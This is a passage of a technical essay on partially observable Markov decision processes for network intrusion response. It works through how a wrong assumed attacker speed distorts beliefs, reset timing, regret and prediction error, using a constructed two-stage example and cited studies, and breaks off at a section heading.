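# Planning under partial observability when the model has the attacker's speed wrong

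## How a planner tracks a hidden attacker, and where speed enters

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for acting over time when the true state is hidden and only noisy signals of it are available. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers applied it to problems such as machine maintenance, where stopping a machine to inspect it and running it with a worn part both cost money. Roboticists adopted the model later, and computer security researchers now use it for intrusion response, which means deciding what to do about an attacker who may already be inside a network.

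Defending against an intruder fits the POMDP framework closely. The defender rarely sees the intruder and instead gets a stream of alerts from detection software, many of them false. Every countermeasure, such as killing a process or rebuilding a server, disrupts somebody's legitimate work. Reacting to each alert causes a lot of disruption, but waiting for certainty usually means waiting until the damage is done. A POMDP measures disruption and damage on one scale and finds the best compromise, provided that someone supplies the model's parameters. One of these is the intruder's speed, which is usually a guess.

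### The parts of the model

Time is divided into steps of, say, one hour. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) defines the model by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible signals (observations), and three functions. The transition model $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the defender takes action $a$. The observation model $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of signal $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The third is a reward function or, in most security work, a cost function $c(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each combination of state and action.

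Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of a cost with each step into the future. McAbee, Tummala and McEachen (2021), in *The use of partially observable Markov decision processes*, point out that in security a defender incurs the cost of countermeasures now, while the penalty for a successful attack falls only in the final stage, so a low $\gamma$ favours doing nothing.

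The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how long the intruder has been in the present state.

### Predict, then correct

One signal does not identify the state, so a rule that chooses an action from the latest alert alone performs poorly. The defender needs some memory of earlier alerts and actions. The full log grows without limit, so planners usually keep a belief instead, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given all past actions and signals. When the model is known, a planner using the belief can do as well as one using the full log.

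Bayes' rule updates the belief in two moves. The planner first predicts where the system has gone during the step, using the transition model and ignoring the new signal:

$$\bar b(s')=\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

It then corrects the prediction, multiplying each state's probability by the chance of the observed signal in that state and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_x O(o\mid x,a)\,\bar b(x)}$$

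An hour without alerts is evidence that the intruder has not got far. The more often the detector would have fired if he had, the stronger that evidence is.

Choosing an action takes a second calculation. Write $V(b)$ for the lowest expected cost from belief $b$ onwards. Spaan gives the equation for rewards; for costs it reads

$$V(b)=\min_a\Big[\sum_s c(s,a)\,b(s)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

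where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that would follow action $a$ and signal $o$. The planner imagines each action, each signal that might come next, the belief it would then hold, and so on forwards. Both $P(o\mid b,a)$, the chance of a signal, and $b_{a,o}$ come out of the predict step, so both contain $T$.

The planner therefore uses the transition model both to estimate where the intruder probably is now, in the belief update, and to work out how much longer the defender can wait, in the look-ahead. Correcting a wrong speed in the tracking software but keeping the old response rules would fix the position estimate and leave the timing of the response uncorrected.

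### What a policy looks like

The solution to a POMDP is a policy, which in its most direct form maps beliefs to actions. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so most practical methods either compute good actions for a sample of beliefs or search forward from the current belief each time the planner must choose an action.

A policy can also take the form of a finite-state controller, which is a fixed set of nodes, each with an action attached, and arrows that show which node comes next after each signal. Once built, it runs without computing a belief. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, studied a network of four machines, each either compromised or clean, and drew the optimal policies as graphs of this kind. Some had over 100,000 nodes and more than 300,000 edges. Even in one of the simpler cases, where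 the attacker sat idle with probability 0.9 at each step and the detector had a false alarm rate of 0.1, the graph contained a long chain of nodes to deal with the chance that repeated false alarms were hiding a real compromise. The attacker speed that the designers assumed when they computed the controller shaped every node and arrow, but the finished graph doesn't show that assumption.

### Intrusion response in this form

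*Feedback Control Applied to Survivability* (Kreidl and Frazier, 2004) describes an early working system that protected a Linux web server against an automated internet worm. Its states followed the worm's progress: no attack, scanning, breaking in, downloading the payload, installing it, and using the server to attack others. Three streams of anomaly scores, for kernel, process and network activity, each gave an alert or no alert every fifth of a second. The controller could wait, kill a suspicious process, or call for a full recovery.

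Kreidl and Frazier estimated most of the transition probabilities by running one variant of the worm many times and counting. These training runs could not provide the probability that an attack begins in a given step, so they used what they call a "best guess". They add that the better the sensors detect the attack, the less the result depends on this number.

They then released a variant that was missing from the training data. It broke in faster and spent longer downloading and installing, so the controller had the wrong speed for several stages at once. Although the tracking got worse, the controller still killed the attacker's shell as soon as the break-in succeeded. This is encouraging, but Kreidl and Frazier say that they show single runs with no statistical weight. They had also picked the response thresholds by hand because the exact optimisation took too much computation. The transition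 model therefore acted only in the belief update, so the experiment didn't test look-ahead with the wrong speed.

The planner models the attacker as part of the environment. Booker and Musman justify this by arguing that if the opponent's strategy is fixed, and either known or estimated from data, a planner can include it in the transition function and treat a two-player game as a one-player problem. They prefer this to solving the game because game solvers can handle only small cases, and their cautious solutions do not necessarily exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The drawback is that the transition probabilities then contain everything the defender assumes about the attacker.

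*On Threshold Properties of the Optimal Policy for POMDPs* (Miehling, 2017) examines when a defender should reset a network. The defender can either let the system continue or reset it, which always returns it to its initial state. Under suitable conditions, the optimal policy is a threshold on belief, so the defender waits until it believes the system's state is bad enough to justify a reset.

Similar results for machines are decades old. *Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Albright, 1979) gave conditions for two hidden states. *Some Monotonicity Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Lovejoy, 1987) treated a simple replacement problem with beliefs ordered by likelihood ratio, where one belief is worse than another if the ratio of their probabilities rises steadily with the severity of the state. But in a network, an intruder who holds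 the mail server and one who holds the file server may be equally far along, or not comparable at all. *Monotonicity properties for two-action partially observable Markov decision processes* (Miehling and Teneketzis, 2020) extended the ordering to such cases under stricter conditions.

A threshold also makes the problem far easier to solve. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) proves a threshold result for a replicated service whose nodes may be healthy, compromised or crashed. With no periodic recoveries, a search over thresholds took about 12 minutes to find a good policy, while a standard exact method had not converged after 10,000 minutes. As is usual, Hammar and Stadler estimated how alerts behave from data, in this case 25,000 samples, but treated the probability that an attacker compromises a node in a given step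 as a setting. They say its value can come from domain knowledge or measurement. Measuring it is likely to be harder, because a defender can collect alerts continuously but should see fewer successful intrusions.

Recent papers still use this formulation. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which studies industrial control networks, the defender cannot observe the attacker's progression and works from network measurements. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) writes the transition model as $P_\theta$ because it depends on the attacker's tactics, $\theta$, which are generally unknown.

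### A running example

The following example is constructed, and its numbers describe no real network. An intruder has two steps to make, from stage 0 (at the door) to stage 1 (inside) to stage 2 (the asset). In each hour he completes the step he is working on with probability $q$, and he never makes two steps in one hour. This $q$ is the attacker speed, or progression rate. After his move the detector either sounds or stays silent:

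| Stage | Chance of an alert in the hour |
|---|---|
| 0, at the door | 0.1 |
| 1, inside | 0.3 |
| 2, at the asset | 0.6 |

The defender then waits or resets. A reset carries a penalty of 1 and returns the intruder to stage 0. If the intruder reaches the asset, the defender incurs a penalty of 20, applied once per reset cycle. The planner uses $q=0.05$, but the true value may be $0.20$.

Because the loss is counted only once, a defender who never reset would incur a cost of 20 once and nothing afterward. The example therefore requires at least one reset every 12 hours, much as Hammar and Stadler limit the time between recoveries. Counting the loss once also means that an hour at stage 2 after the loss costs nothing, whereas threshold theorems generally require costs that rise with the stage. A threshold is thus a sensible rule for this defender, but it is not proven optimal.

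Suppose the defender has just reset and is certain that the attacker is at stage 0. After an hour, the predict step uses the assumed speed to give 0.95 for stage 0 and 0.05 for stage 1. If an alert sounds, the correct step multiplies these by 0.1 and 0.3, giving 0.095 and 0.015, and after rescaling the probability of stage 1 is about 14 percent. If the hour is silent, it is about 4 percent. If a second alert follows the first, the belief is roughly 59 percent for stage 0, 38 percent for stage 1 and 3 percent for the asset. Even after two alerts in a row, the planner's belief is that the intruder is probably still outside, and the assumed 0.05 chance of advancing each hour contributes substantially to that result.

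### What a constant speed implies, and three ways to get it wrong

A constant $q$ implies that the time a step takes follows a geometric distribution. A step finishes in hour $n$ with probability $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, and the mean time is $1/q$ hours. At $q=0.05$ a step takes 20 hours on average and the whole attack takes 40, while at $q=0.20$ the averages are 5 and 10 hours. With $q=0.05$, half of all steps finish within 14 hours and about 13 percent take more than 40, yet the single most likely hour for success is the first. The process is also memoryless, so an attacker who has worked on a step for 30 hours has the same expected time left as one who has just started.

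The assumed model is the one the planner computes with, and the true model is the one that generates events. Misspecification is any difference between them, and differences in speed can take three forms.

The mildest error is a wrong value. The intruder advances with a constant probability of 0.20, but the planner uses 0.05. The planner's model has the right form, so correcting the number would remove the error entirely.

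The attacker's speed can also change during an intrusion, for example when he gets hold of an administrator's password and speeds up, or when he lies low for a week. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025), written in 2010, discusses strategic attackers, including one who suppresses or delays activity when he expects monitoring to be most intense. The correct $q$ then varies from hour to hour, so no constant value is correct throughout. Kreidl and Frazier had already conceded that the assumption of constant probabilities never strictly holds in practice. They expected their method to cope if the parameters drifted slowly, which seems reasonable for background traffic but optimistic for an opponent who is watching the defender.

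The model has the wrong form when waiting times are not geometric. Suppose the intruder runs a script that takes exactly 20 hours. Setting $q=0.05$ gives the correct mean, but after 19 hours the planner still gives him a 5 percent chance of finishing in the next hour, when in fact he is certain to. No choice of $q$ fixes this, because a geometric model gives the same chance of finishing in each hour, however long the script has been running.

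Kreidl shows that the form of the process matters so much because of partial observability. If the defender could see every change of state, the best policy would depend on the waiting times only through their means, so a model with the right average would be enough. With imperfect detectors, decisions no longer coincide with state changes, the time already spent in a stage becomes relevant, and the belief update given above is no longer valid in general. It remains valid when durations are exponential, the continuous-time counterpart of the geometric distribution. Otherwise the modeller has to add the elapsed time to the state, which makes the problem bigger and requires knowing the shape of the distribution as well as its mean.

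Misspecification in the strict sense covers changing values and wrong forms, since in both cases the true model lies outside the family of constant speeds. In a single incident, these cases are hard to tell from each other or from a constant speed. An intruder who gets through the door in three hours easily fits $q=0.20$, but he also fits $q=0.05$ with some luck (the chance is about 14 percent), a slow attacker who has just found a better tool, or a three-hour script.

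## What a wrong speed does to beliefs, actions and costs

A wrong value of $q$ distorts both the belief and the look-ahead, so the defender resets at the wrong times. The running example is small enough to work through the effect by hand.

### Three quiet hours and an alert

The defender has just reset. The detector stays silent for three hours and sounds in the fourth. Two planners receive these signals, and both have the correct alert probabilities (0.1 at the door, 0.3 inside, 0.6 at the asset). They differ only in the speed they assume. After each hour, the predict and correct steps give these probabilities:

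| Hour | Signal | Intruder has moved, $q=0.05$ | Asset reached, $q=0.05$ | Intruder has moved, $q=0.20$ | Asset reached, $q=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silence | 3.9% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| 2 | silence | 6.9% | 0.1% | 26.9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | silence | 9.1% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| 4 | alert | 33.1% | 3.0% | 76.3% | 25.5% |

The planner with $q=0.20$ starts the fourth hour with beliefs of 66.1 percent on stage 0, 30.6 percent on stage 1 and 3.3 percent on stage 2. The predict step changes these to 52.9, 37.7 and 9.5 percent. The update for the alert multiplies them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and rescaling gives 23.7, 50.8 and 25.5 percent. The planner with $q=0.05$ starts the hour with 90.9, 8.9 and 0.2 percent, predicts 86.4, 13.0 and 0.6 percent, and ends at 66.9, 30.1 and 3.0 percent after the same alert.

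If the true speed is 0.20, the higher figures are correct. The intruder would hold the asset after about 1 in 4 resets followed by exactly these signals, while the slow-speed planner calculates the chance as about 1 in 34.

### Why the quiet hours mislead

After a silent hour, either the intruder is still at the door, or he is inside and the detector missed him, which happens in 70 percent of the hours he spends at stage 1. A planner that assumes a slow intruder gives the second possibility very little weight from the start. After three silent hours, it still assigns a 91 percent probability to the intruder being at the door, compared with 66 percent for the planner that assumes a fast intruder.

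The odds make this exact. Write $r$ for the probability of stage 1 divided by the probability of stage 0. One hour changes it to

$$r' = L\left(r+\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

where $L$ is 3 after an alert (0.3 divided by 0.1) and $7/9$ after a silence (0.7 divided by 0.9). The predict step adds $q/(1-q)$, which is 0.053 for the slow speed and 0.25 for the fast one. A silence then removes two ninths of the total, whichever speed the planner assumes. The evidence is equally strong for both planners, so the gap between them comes entirely from the predict step, where the slow-speed planner adds only about a fifth as much each hour. If the silence went on for ever, $r$ would level off at 3.5 times $q/(1-q)$. Counting the asset as well, the slow-speed planner would never put more than 16 percent on the intruder having moved, while the correct figure would approach 52 percent.

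Since $r$ is zero after a reset, it always equals $q/(1-q)$ times a number that depends only on the signals. In the four hours above, that number is 0.78, 1.38, 1.85 and 8.56. The fast-speed odds are therefore 4.75 times the slow-speed odds after any sequence of signals. The asset is two steps away, so the error compounds there, and in hour 4 the odds of stage 2 against stage 0 differ by a factor of 24.

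Statisticians have long studied the narrower problem of whether the intruder has moved at all. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes a procedure that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s for detecting a change that arrives with a constant probability per step. The procedure raises the alarm when the probability that the change has happened crosses a threshold. As the assumed probability of change per step goes to zero, Shiryaev's statistic converges to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which has the same form as the signals-only number above. A defender could track that number without specifying a speed, but he would still need to decide how high it may go before he resets, and the right level depends on how fast the intruder moves.

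A constant factor in the odds matters much less when the evidence is strong. With the example's detector, an alert in the first hour gives stage 1 a probability of 14 percent at the slow speed and 43 percent at the fast one. If the detector instead raised an alert in 1 percent of hours at stage 0 and 90 percent at stage 1, these probabilities would be 83 and 96 percent. The odds would still differ by a factor of 4.75, but both planners would reset.

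This may be why *Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode* (2012), a study of optical equipment, found so little sensitivity to wrong transition rates. It simulated equipment that moved back and forth between a good and a degraded state, then recomputed the probability of the degraded state with wrong rates, one of them ten times too low. The probability curves did not change severely. Because that equipment also recovers by itself, an old error has less chance to build up than in an intrusion that only moves forward.

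*An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case in which the observation model is right and the dynamics are wrong. González and colleagues point out that a wrong starting belief introduces error once, whereas wrong dynamics can add error at every prediction step. The correction step may then shrink or enlarge the error, as hour 4 of the example shows. After the prediction step, the planners are 34 percentage points apart on whether the intruder has moved. The alert widens the gap to 43 points, while a silence would have narrowed it to 28. The average gap, weighted by how often each signal occurs at the true speed of 0.20, is 31 points, slightly smaller than before the correction. González and colleagues show that in some models the correction step widens the gap even on average.

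### The same threshold, different actions

Suppose the defender resets when the probability that the intruder has moved exceeds 50 percent. With $q=0.20$, he resets on the first alert if it comes in the second hour or later. With $q=0.05$, he never resets on a first alert, because it raises the probability to at most 45 percent, however long the silence before it.

In the sequence above, the slow-speed defender therefore waits for a second alert. If the true speed is 0.20, the chance that the intruder holds the asset rises from 25 to 36 percent during the next hour, and there is a 63 percent chance of no alert in that hour. If none comes, the defender lowers its estimate of the probability that the intruder has moved, from 33 percent to 30 percent. The correct probability is 73 percent.

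The 50 percent threshold is only an illustration. A real planner would compute its threshold by looking ahead using the assumed attacker speed, so an error in that speed would make the threshold wrong too.

### Resetting by the clock

To isolate the cost of bad timing, switch the detector off. All the defender can do now is reset every $n$ hours, and choosing $n$ is the whole policy. The intruder reaches the asset within a cycle if he completes two steps in $n$ hours, which has probability

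$$P = 1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

The terms subtracted from 1 are the chance that he completes no step and the chance that he completes exactly one. A cycle costs 1 for the reset and 20 if the asset falls, so the average cost per hour is

$$\frac{1+20P}{n}$$

| Reset every | Asset lost per cycle, $q=0.05$ | Hourly cost, $q=0.05$ | Asset lost per cycle, $q=0.20$ | Hourly cost, $q=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
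| 1 hour | 0% | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 2 hours | 0.3% | 0.525 | 4.0% | **0.900** |
| 3 hours | 0.7% | 0.382 | 10.4% | 1.027 |
| 4 hours | 1.4% | 0.320 | 18.1% | 1.154 |
| 5 hours | 2.3% | 0.290 | 26.3% | 1.251 |
| 8 hours | 5.7% | **0.268** | 49.7% | 1.367 |
| 12 hours | 11.8% | 0.281 | 72.5% | 1.292 |

Among all reset intervals up to the 12-hour limit, 8 hours is best against the slow intruder and 2 hours against the fast one. Against the slow intruder, the cost changes very little near its minimum. It is 0.270 when resetting every 7 hours and 0.269 when resetting every 9, so being only slightly wrong about the speed adds almost nothing to the defender's cost.

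A defender who mistakes a fast intruder for a slow one does badly. Eight hours is the worst interval against the fast intruder, partly because the loss is counted only once per cycle, which is also why the cost falls again towards 12 hours. Half of all cycles end with the intruder at the asset, and this loss rate is not affected by that way of counting.

### Regret and prediction error

Let $C(a,t)$ be the hourly cost of the policy that is best for the assumed speed $a$ when the true speed is $t$. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best policy for the true speed, $C(a,t)-C(t,t)$. Relative regret is regret divided by $C(t,t)$. Prediction error is the real cost minus the cost predicted for the assumed speed, $C(a,t)-C(a,a)$.

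| Assumed speed | True speed | Expected cost | Real cost | Best possible cost | Regret | Relative regret | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.268 | 1.367 | 0.900 | 0.467 | 52% | +1.099 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 96% | −0.375 |

Absolute and relative regret rank the two mistakes differently. Underestimating the intruder's speed adds more cost per hour, but overestimating it nearly doubles a cost that could have been small. For a defender whose losses are in money or downtime, absolute regret is more useful because it can be weighted by probabilities. A defender choosing between the 2-hour and 8-hour schedules should choose 2 hours once the chance of a fast intruder exceeds about 36 percent, since $0.36\times0.467$ roughly equals $0.64\times0.257$. Relative regret is useful for comparing systems whose costs are on different scales,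 but it makes any mistake look large when the best possible cost is close to zero. Some planners choose a policy by its largest regret, and the choice of measure can change which policy they choose.

Prediction error is the regret plus the difference between the best possible costs against the two intruders, which the defender could not have avoided even with perfect knowledge of the speed. In the upper row, the error of 1.099 consists of 0.467 from regret and 0.632 from this difference. In the lower row, the difference is −0.632, which outweighs the regret. That defender expected a cost of 0.900 an hour and incurs 0.525. Because his cost is lower than he expected, he sees no sign of a problem, even though it is almost twice what it needs to be.

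*CSLE* (2026) presents a platform for training automated defenders in simulation and then testing them in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a network that runs real software and real attacks. In one test, the probability that an intrusion began in a given step was 0.01 in the twin. The researchers trained defenders in simulations with other probabilities and ran them in the twin. Even small errors in the probability led to large prediction error, making the predicted performance noticeably wrong. The defenders' actual performance in the twin varied only a little, so regret was probably small.

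This is good news for the defender, but the test is narrow. The parameter affects when an intrusion starts but not how fast it proceeds, because the model has a single state for an ongoing intrusion. The true value stayed at 0.01 throughout, and each result averages five evaluations.

Other tests don't measure cost. Cole and Outkin (2023), in *AI-POMDP Modeling for the Cyber-Defense of Joint Ground Station and Satellite Systems*, describe a POMDP that specialists at Sandia National Laboratories configured by hand, and report that its response stayed "reasonable" when the attacker departed from the modelled attack. Such a response could still come too late or too often, and only a comparison of costs would show it.

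### Planning on an average speed

A defender who is unsure of the attacker's speed might assign 80 percent probability to 0.05 and 20 percent to 0.20. The simplest plan is to treat the mean, $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.20=0.08$, as the true speed. The best interval for $q=0.08$ is 5 hours, with a predicted cost of 0.417.

Full averaging computes each interval's cost against each intruder, then takes the weighted average of the costs instead of the speeds. It also selects 5 hours, with an expected cost of $0.8\times0.290+0.2\times1.251=0.482$. The mean-speed planner therefore chooses the right interval but mispredicts its cost by 0.065. This error causes no regret if the 80/20 mixture is treated as the true model.

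Using the intruder's mean speed makes the predicted loss too low because he needs two steps to succeed. Over a short interval, his chance of success grows roughly with the square of his speed, and the average of the squared speeds is larger than the square of the average speed. At 5 hours, the mean speed implies a loss in 5.4 percent of cycles, while the mixture of speeds gives 7.1 percent.

The mean speed and full averaging agree on 5 hours partly by luck. Every interval from 5 to 12 hours has an expected cost between 0.482 and 0.488, and if the example allowed 13 hours, full averaging would select 13, again because hours after a loss add no cost. With a 90/10 prior, the mean speed selects 6 hours and full averaging selects 7. Choosing 6 instead of 7 adds 0.002 an hour to the expected cost, which few defenders would notice.

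Averaging parameters is not always this harmless. In *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Li and Denton (2023) constructed a small problem with two candidate models. An action that usually leaves the state unchanged in one model usually switches it in the other. Averaging the models sets every transition probability to 0.5, so the mean model contains no information about how either action affects the state. From a uniform starting belief, the mean-model policy earned 8.40, a policy that kept the two models separate earned 8.95, and a planner given the true model earned 9.27.

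*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) reports a similar pattern for problems where the state is visible. The mean model may be nearly optimal when the candidate models are similar, and the gain from full averaging tends to grow as the models become less similar. Two attacker speeds call for the same action at different times, so the difference between the models is fairly mild even when one speed is four times the other.

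The last measure is the value of knowing the intruder's speed. A defender told the speed in advance would use an 8-hour schedule against the slow intruder and a 2-hour schedule against the fast one, for an average cost of $0.8\times0.268+0.2\times0.900=0.394$ an hour. Without that knowledge, his best choice is the 5-hour schedule, which averages 0.482. The difference, about 0.088 an hour or 18 percent of his costs, is the most he should pay to learn the speed with certainty. It also equals the average regret of the 5-hour schedule, which is 0.022 against the slow intruder and 0.351 against the fast one. Most of the value comes from the fast intruder, even though it is the less likely case.

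### Testing a larger model

A realistic network has no formula like $(1+20P)/n$, but a cross-evaluation gives the same measures by running policies built for each assumed speed against each true speed.

The analyst begins with a grid of speeds that covers the credible range. For attacker speed, it is better to space the grid by a constant ratio (0.025, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40) than by a constant difference, because the error in the odds depends on the ratio between the assumed and true speeds. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same kind of test to plans for power lines, but sorts its cases by the largest difference between an assumed and a true probability. It classes a difference of up to 0.2 as a small error. By that measure, assuming a speed of 0.05 when the true speed is 0.20 would be a small error, because the difference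 is only 0.15, even though the intruder is four times as fast as the planner assumes.

For each assumed speed, the analyst computes a policy and runs it in a simulator where the intruder moves at the true speed. During the run, the planner must keep updating its belief with the assumed speed, because a defender who doesn't know the true speed can't track with it. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, separate this case from one they call policy transfer, where a controller tracks the state with the true model and only the rule for acting comes from the wrong one. They derive performance guarantees for both. Testing only policy transfer would leave out all the error in the belief table above, but running both versions is useful because the difference in regret between them is the regret caused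 by bad tracking.

If the policy is a finite-state controller, the analyst can skip the simulation. The controller's arrows already contain the assumed belief update, so it only remains to find the cost of the finished graph in the true model. Milani Fard, Pineau and Sun (2008), in *A Variance Analysis for POMDP Policy Evaluation*, set out the standard method, which, written for costs, has one linear equation for each pair of a node $i$ and a hidden state $s$:

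$$v_i(s)=c(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}T(s'\mid s,a_i)\,O(o\mid s',a_i)\,v_{j(i,o)}(s')$$

Here $a_i$ is the action at node $i$, and $j(i,o)$ is the node that follows node $i$ after signal $o$. Using the true speed in $T$ gives the real cost, and using the assumed speed gives the expected cost. For Booker and Musman's four machines, which have 16 joint states, a graph of 100,000 nodes would need 1.6 million equations, though most of their coefficients would be zero.

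Milani Fard and colleagues also estimated how uncertain a predicted value is when the transition probabilities come from counts in a limited sample. In a simulated dialogue between a robot and its user, the true value fell within one and within two estimated standard deviations of the prediction about as often as a normal distribution implies. The method needs records of the true state at every step, which they call a strong assumption. For intrusions, such records would usually have to come from a forensic investigation afterwards.

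Most other policies require simulation, and rare, large losses make the results noisy. For the 8-hour schedule against the slow intruder, the hourly cost has a standard deviation of 0.58 across cycles, so estimating it to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 13,000 simulated cycles, and to within 0.001 takes about 1.3 million. If an analyst reports a difference between policies without a confidence interval, the difference may be due to chance.

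Common random numbers reduce the noise in comparisons between policies. For every simulated hour, the analyst draws one random number to decide whether the intruder advances and another to decide whether the detector sounds, and reuses both for every policy. Draws that favor the intruder then tend to raise every policy's cost, so the difference in costs varies less than it would with separate draws. The benefit weakens once the policies reset at different times, because the same number then applies to intruders at different stages.

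Average cost can also hide differences in risk. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *POMDPPlanners*, a software package for such experiments, report the mean with confidence intervals and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst share of runs, such as the worst tenth. Under the 80/20 prior, the expected costs of resetting every 5 hours and every 12 hours differ by less than 0.001, but with the 12-hour schedule the defender loses the asset about 40 percent more often, and fewer resets offset those losses. That difference would matter to a defender who could not survive many losses. Safety counts can mislead as well. Pariente and Indelman note that a robot with no collisions may never have moved. Similarly, a defender who resets every hour never loses the asset but incurs a cost of 1.000 an hour.

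Li and Denton's medical case is an example of a finished grid. Doctors monitor men with low-risk prostate cancer and decide each year whether to take a biopsy, which is painful and can miss the disease. The hidden event is progression to high-risk cancer, and its annual rate differs between four groups of patients. The table gives the relative regret when doctors treat one group using the policy computed for another.

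| True group (annual progression rate) | Johns Hopkins policy | UCSF policy | Toronto policy | PRIAS policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins (6.9%) | 0 | 6.5% | 40.4% | 9.9% |
| UCSF (12.2%) | 5.4% | 0 | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Toronto (10.2%) | 12.3% | 2.4% | 0 | 17.5% |
| PRIAS (8.4%) | 4.2% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0 |

As in the reset example, swapping two models can cause a much larger loss in one direction than in the other. Johns Hopkins patients lose 40 percent under the Toronto policy, while Toronto patients lose 12 percent under the Johns Hopkins policy. Speed is probably not the main reason, because the groups with the most different progression rates, Johns Hopkins and UCSF, lose only 5 to 7 percent by exchanging policies.

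Toronto's blood test sets it apart. There, 43 percent of high-risk patients and 20 percent of low-risk patients have a result in the top band, compared with 24 and 21 percent at Johns Hopkins. A policy that relies on an informative test fails where the test barely separates the two groups. To measure the harm from a wrong speed, an analyst should therefore vary the speed with the detector fixed, then vary both in a separate grid.

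### When nobody can compute the best policy

Computing regret requires $C(t,t)$, the cost of the best policy for a planner that knows the true speed. Nobody can compute this cost for most networks. Even for Li and Denton's problem with two models, two states and six time periods, the exact method took nearly two hours, while their approximation took about two minutes.

Regret is usually measured against the best policy the solver finds when given the true speed, as a substitute for the optimal policy. If a policy built for the wrong speed beats this reference, the regret is negative, which shows that the reference is not optimal. But a poor reference can also go unnoticed. If the solver handles slow intruders well and fast ones badly, the references for fast intruders will perform worse than they should, and underestimating the speed will seem less harmful than it is. Giving every speed the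 same computing time doesn't fix this, because some speeds are harder to solve for.

Regret is better reported as a range than as a single number. The cost of any known policy is an upper limit on the best possible cost. A lower limit comes from solving an easier problem, such as one in which the defender can see the intruder. Subtracting the upper limit from the tested policy's cost gives the smallest regret it could have, and subtracting the lower limit gives the largest. For a related problem, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that one policy's regret is at most 0.29, from a theoretical bound, and at least 0.24, from a calculation on sampled cases.

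The running example shows how wide such a range can be. The 8-hour schedule's regret of 0.467 against the fast intruder is relative only to other fixed schedules. A defender who knows the speed can do better by using the detector. Resetting at any alert, and otherwise after 2 hours, costs 0.839 an hour. A defender who could see the intruder would reset as soon as he got inside and never lose the asset, at a cost of 0.215 an hour. The best alert-based policy must therefore cost between 0.215 and 0.839, so the 8-hour schedule, which costs 1.367, has a regret between 0.528 and 1.152. Better solvers would lower the 0.839 limit, and tighter relaxations would raise the 0.215 limit.

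An analyst can often choose between candidate policies without knowing the best achievable cost, $C(t,t)$. At any one true speed, each candidate's absolute regret is its cost minus the same $C(t,t)$, so the difference between two candidates' regrets equals the difference between their costs. The analyst can estimate this difference at each speed, using common random numbers, and average the results over a prior. He does need $C(t,t)$ to calculate relative regret, which divides by it, or to compare a candidate's worst regret across several speeds, because each speed has its own $C(t,t)$.

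## Position one: plan on the best estimate and check how far it can be wrong

The simplest way to handle an uncertain attacker speed is to choose the most likely value, solve that one model, and check how wrong the value could be before the policy becomes unacceptable. Working systems often do the first two steps already. Kreidl and Frazier used a best guess for the probability that an attack begins, and Hammar and Stadler treated the probability of a compromise as a setting.

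Planning with a single model takes comparatively little computation. Even Li and Denton's small problem took nearly two hours to solve exactly with two candidate models. A single model also makes it easy to explain to the people who have to put up with the resets that a step takes the intruder about 20 hours, so we reset every 8 hours. If the estimate changes, the defender replaces one number and solves again.

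Planning on the best estimate works very well in some fields. In *Performance trade-offs in cyber-physical control applications with multi-connectivity*, Donevski, Leyva Mayorga and colleagues (2021) studied a device that can send each message over a mobile connection, Wi-Fi, or both. Each connection switches between a good and a bad state, and the device sees a connection's state only when it uses it. They estimated the switching probabilities from recorded traffic, and the policy they planned with those estimates earned only about 0.1 percent less than an ideal planner that always sees both connections. But the device can keep its estimates up to date because it gets feedback after every transmission, while a defender has no comparable feedback because he may never notice the intruder.

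Supporters of this position can also point out that small errors do little harm. In the running example without a detector, a defender who assumes $q=0.05$ resets every 8 hours. His regret depends on the true speed as follows:

| True speed | Best interval | Regret per hour | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 7 hours | 0.004 | 1% |
| 0.07 | 6 hours | 0.014 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 4 hours | 0.081 | 16% |
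| 0.20 | 2 hours | 0.467 | 52% |

Doubling the error from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly quadruples the regret, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. Even if the intruder is twice as fast as assumed, the plan's cost is only 16 percent above the best possible cost.

In some problems, small errors cause more regret than this. If the best policy switches abruptly from one plan to a very different one, and the assumed speed lies at the switching point, regret grows in proportion to the error even when the error is small. The general theory therefore guarantees only that regret is at most proportional to the error.

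### A bound for any discounted POMDP

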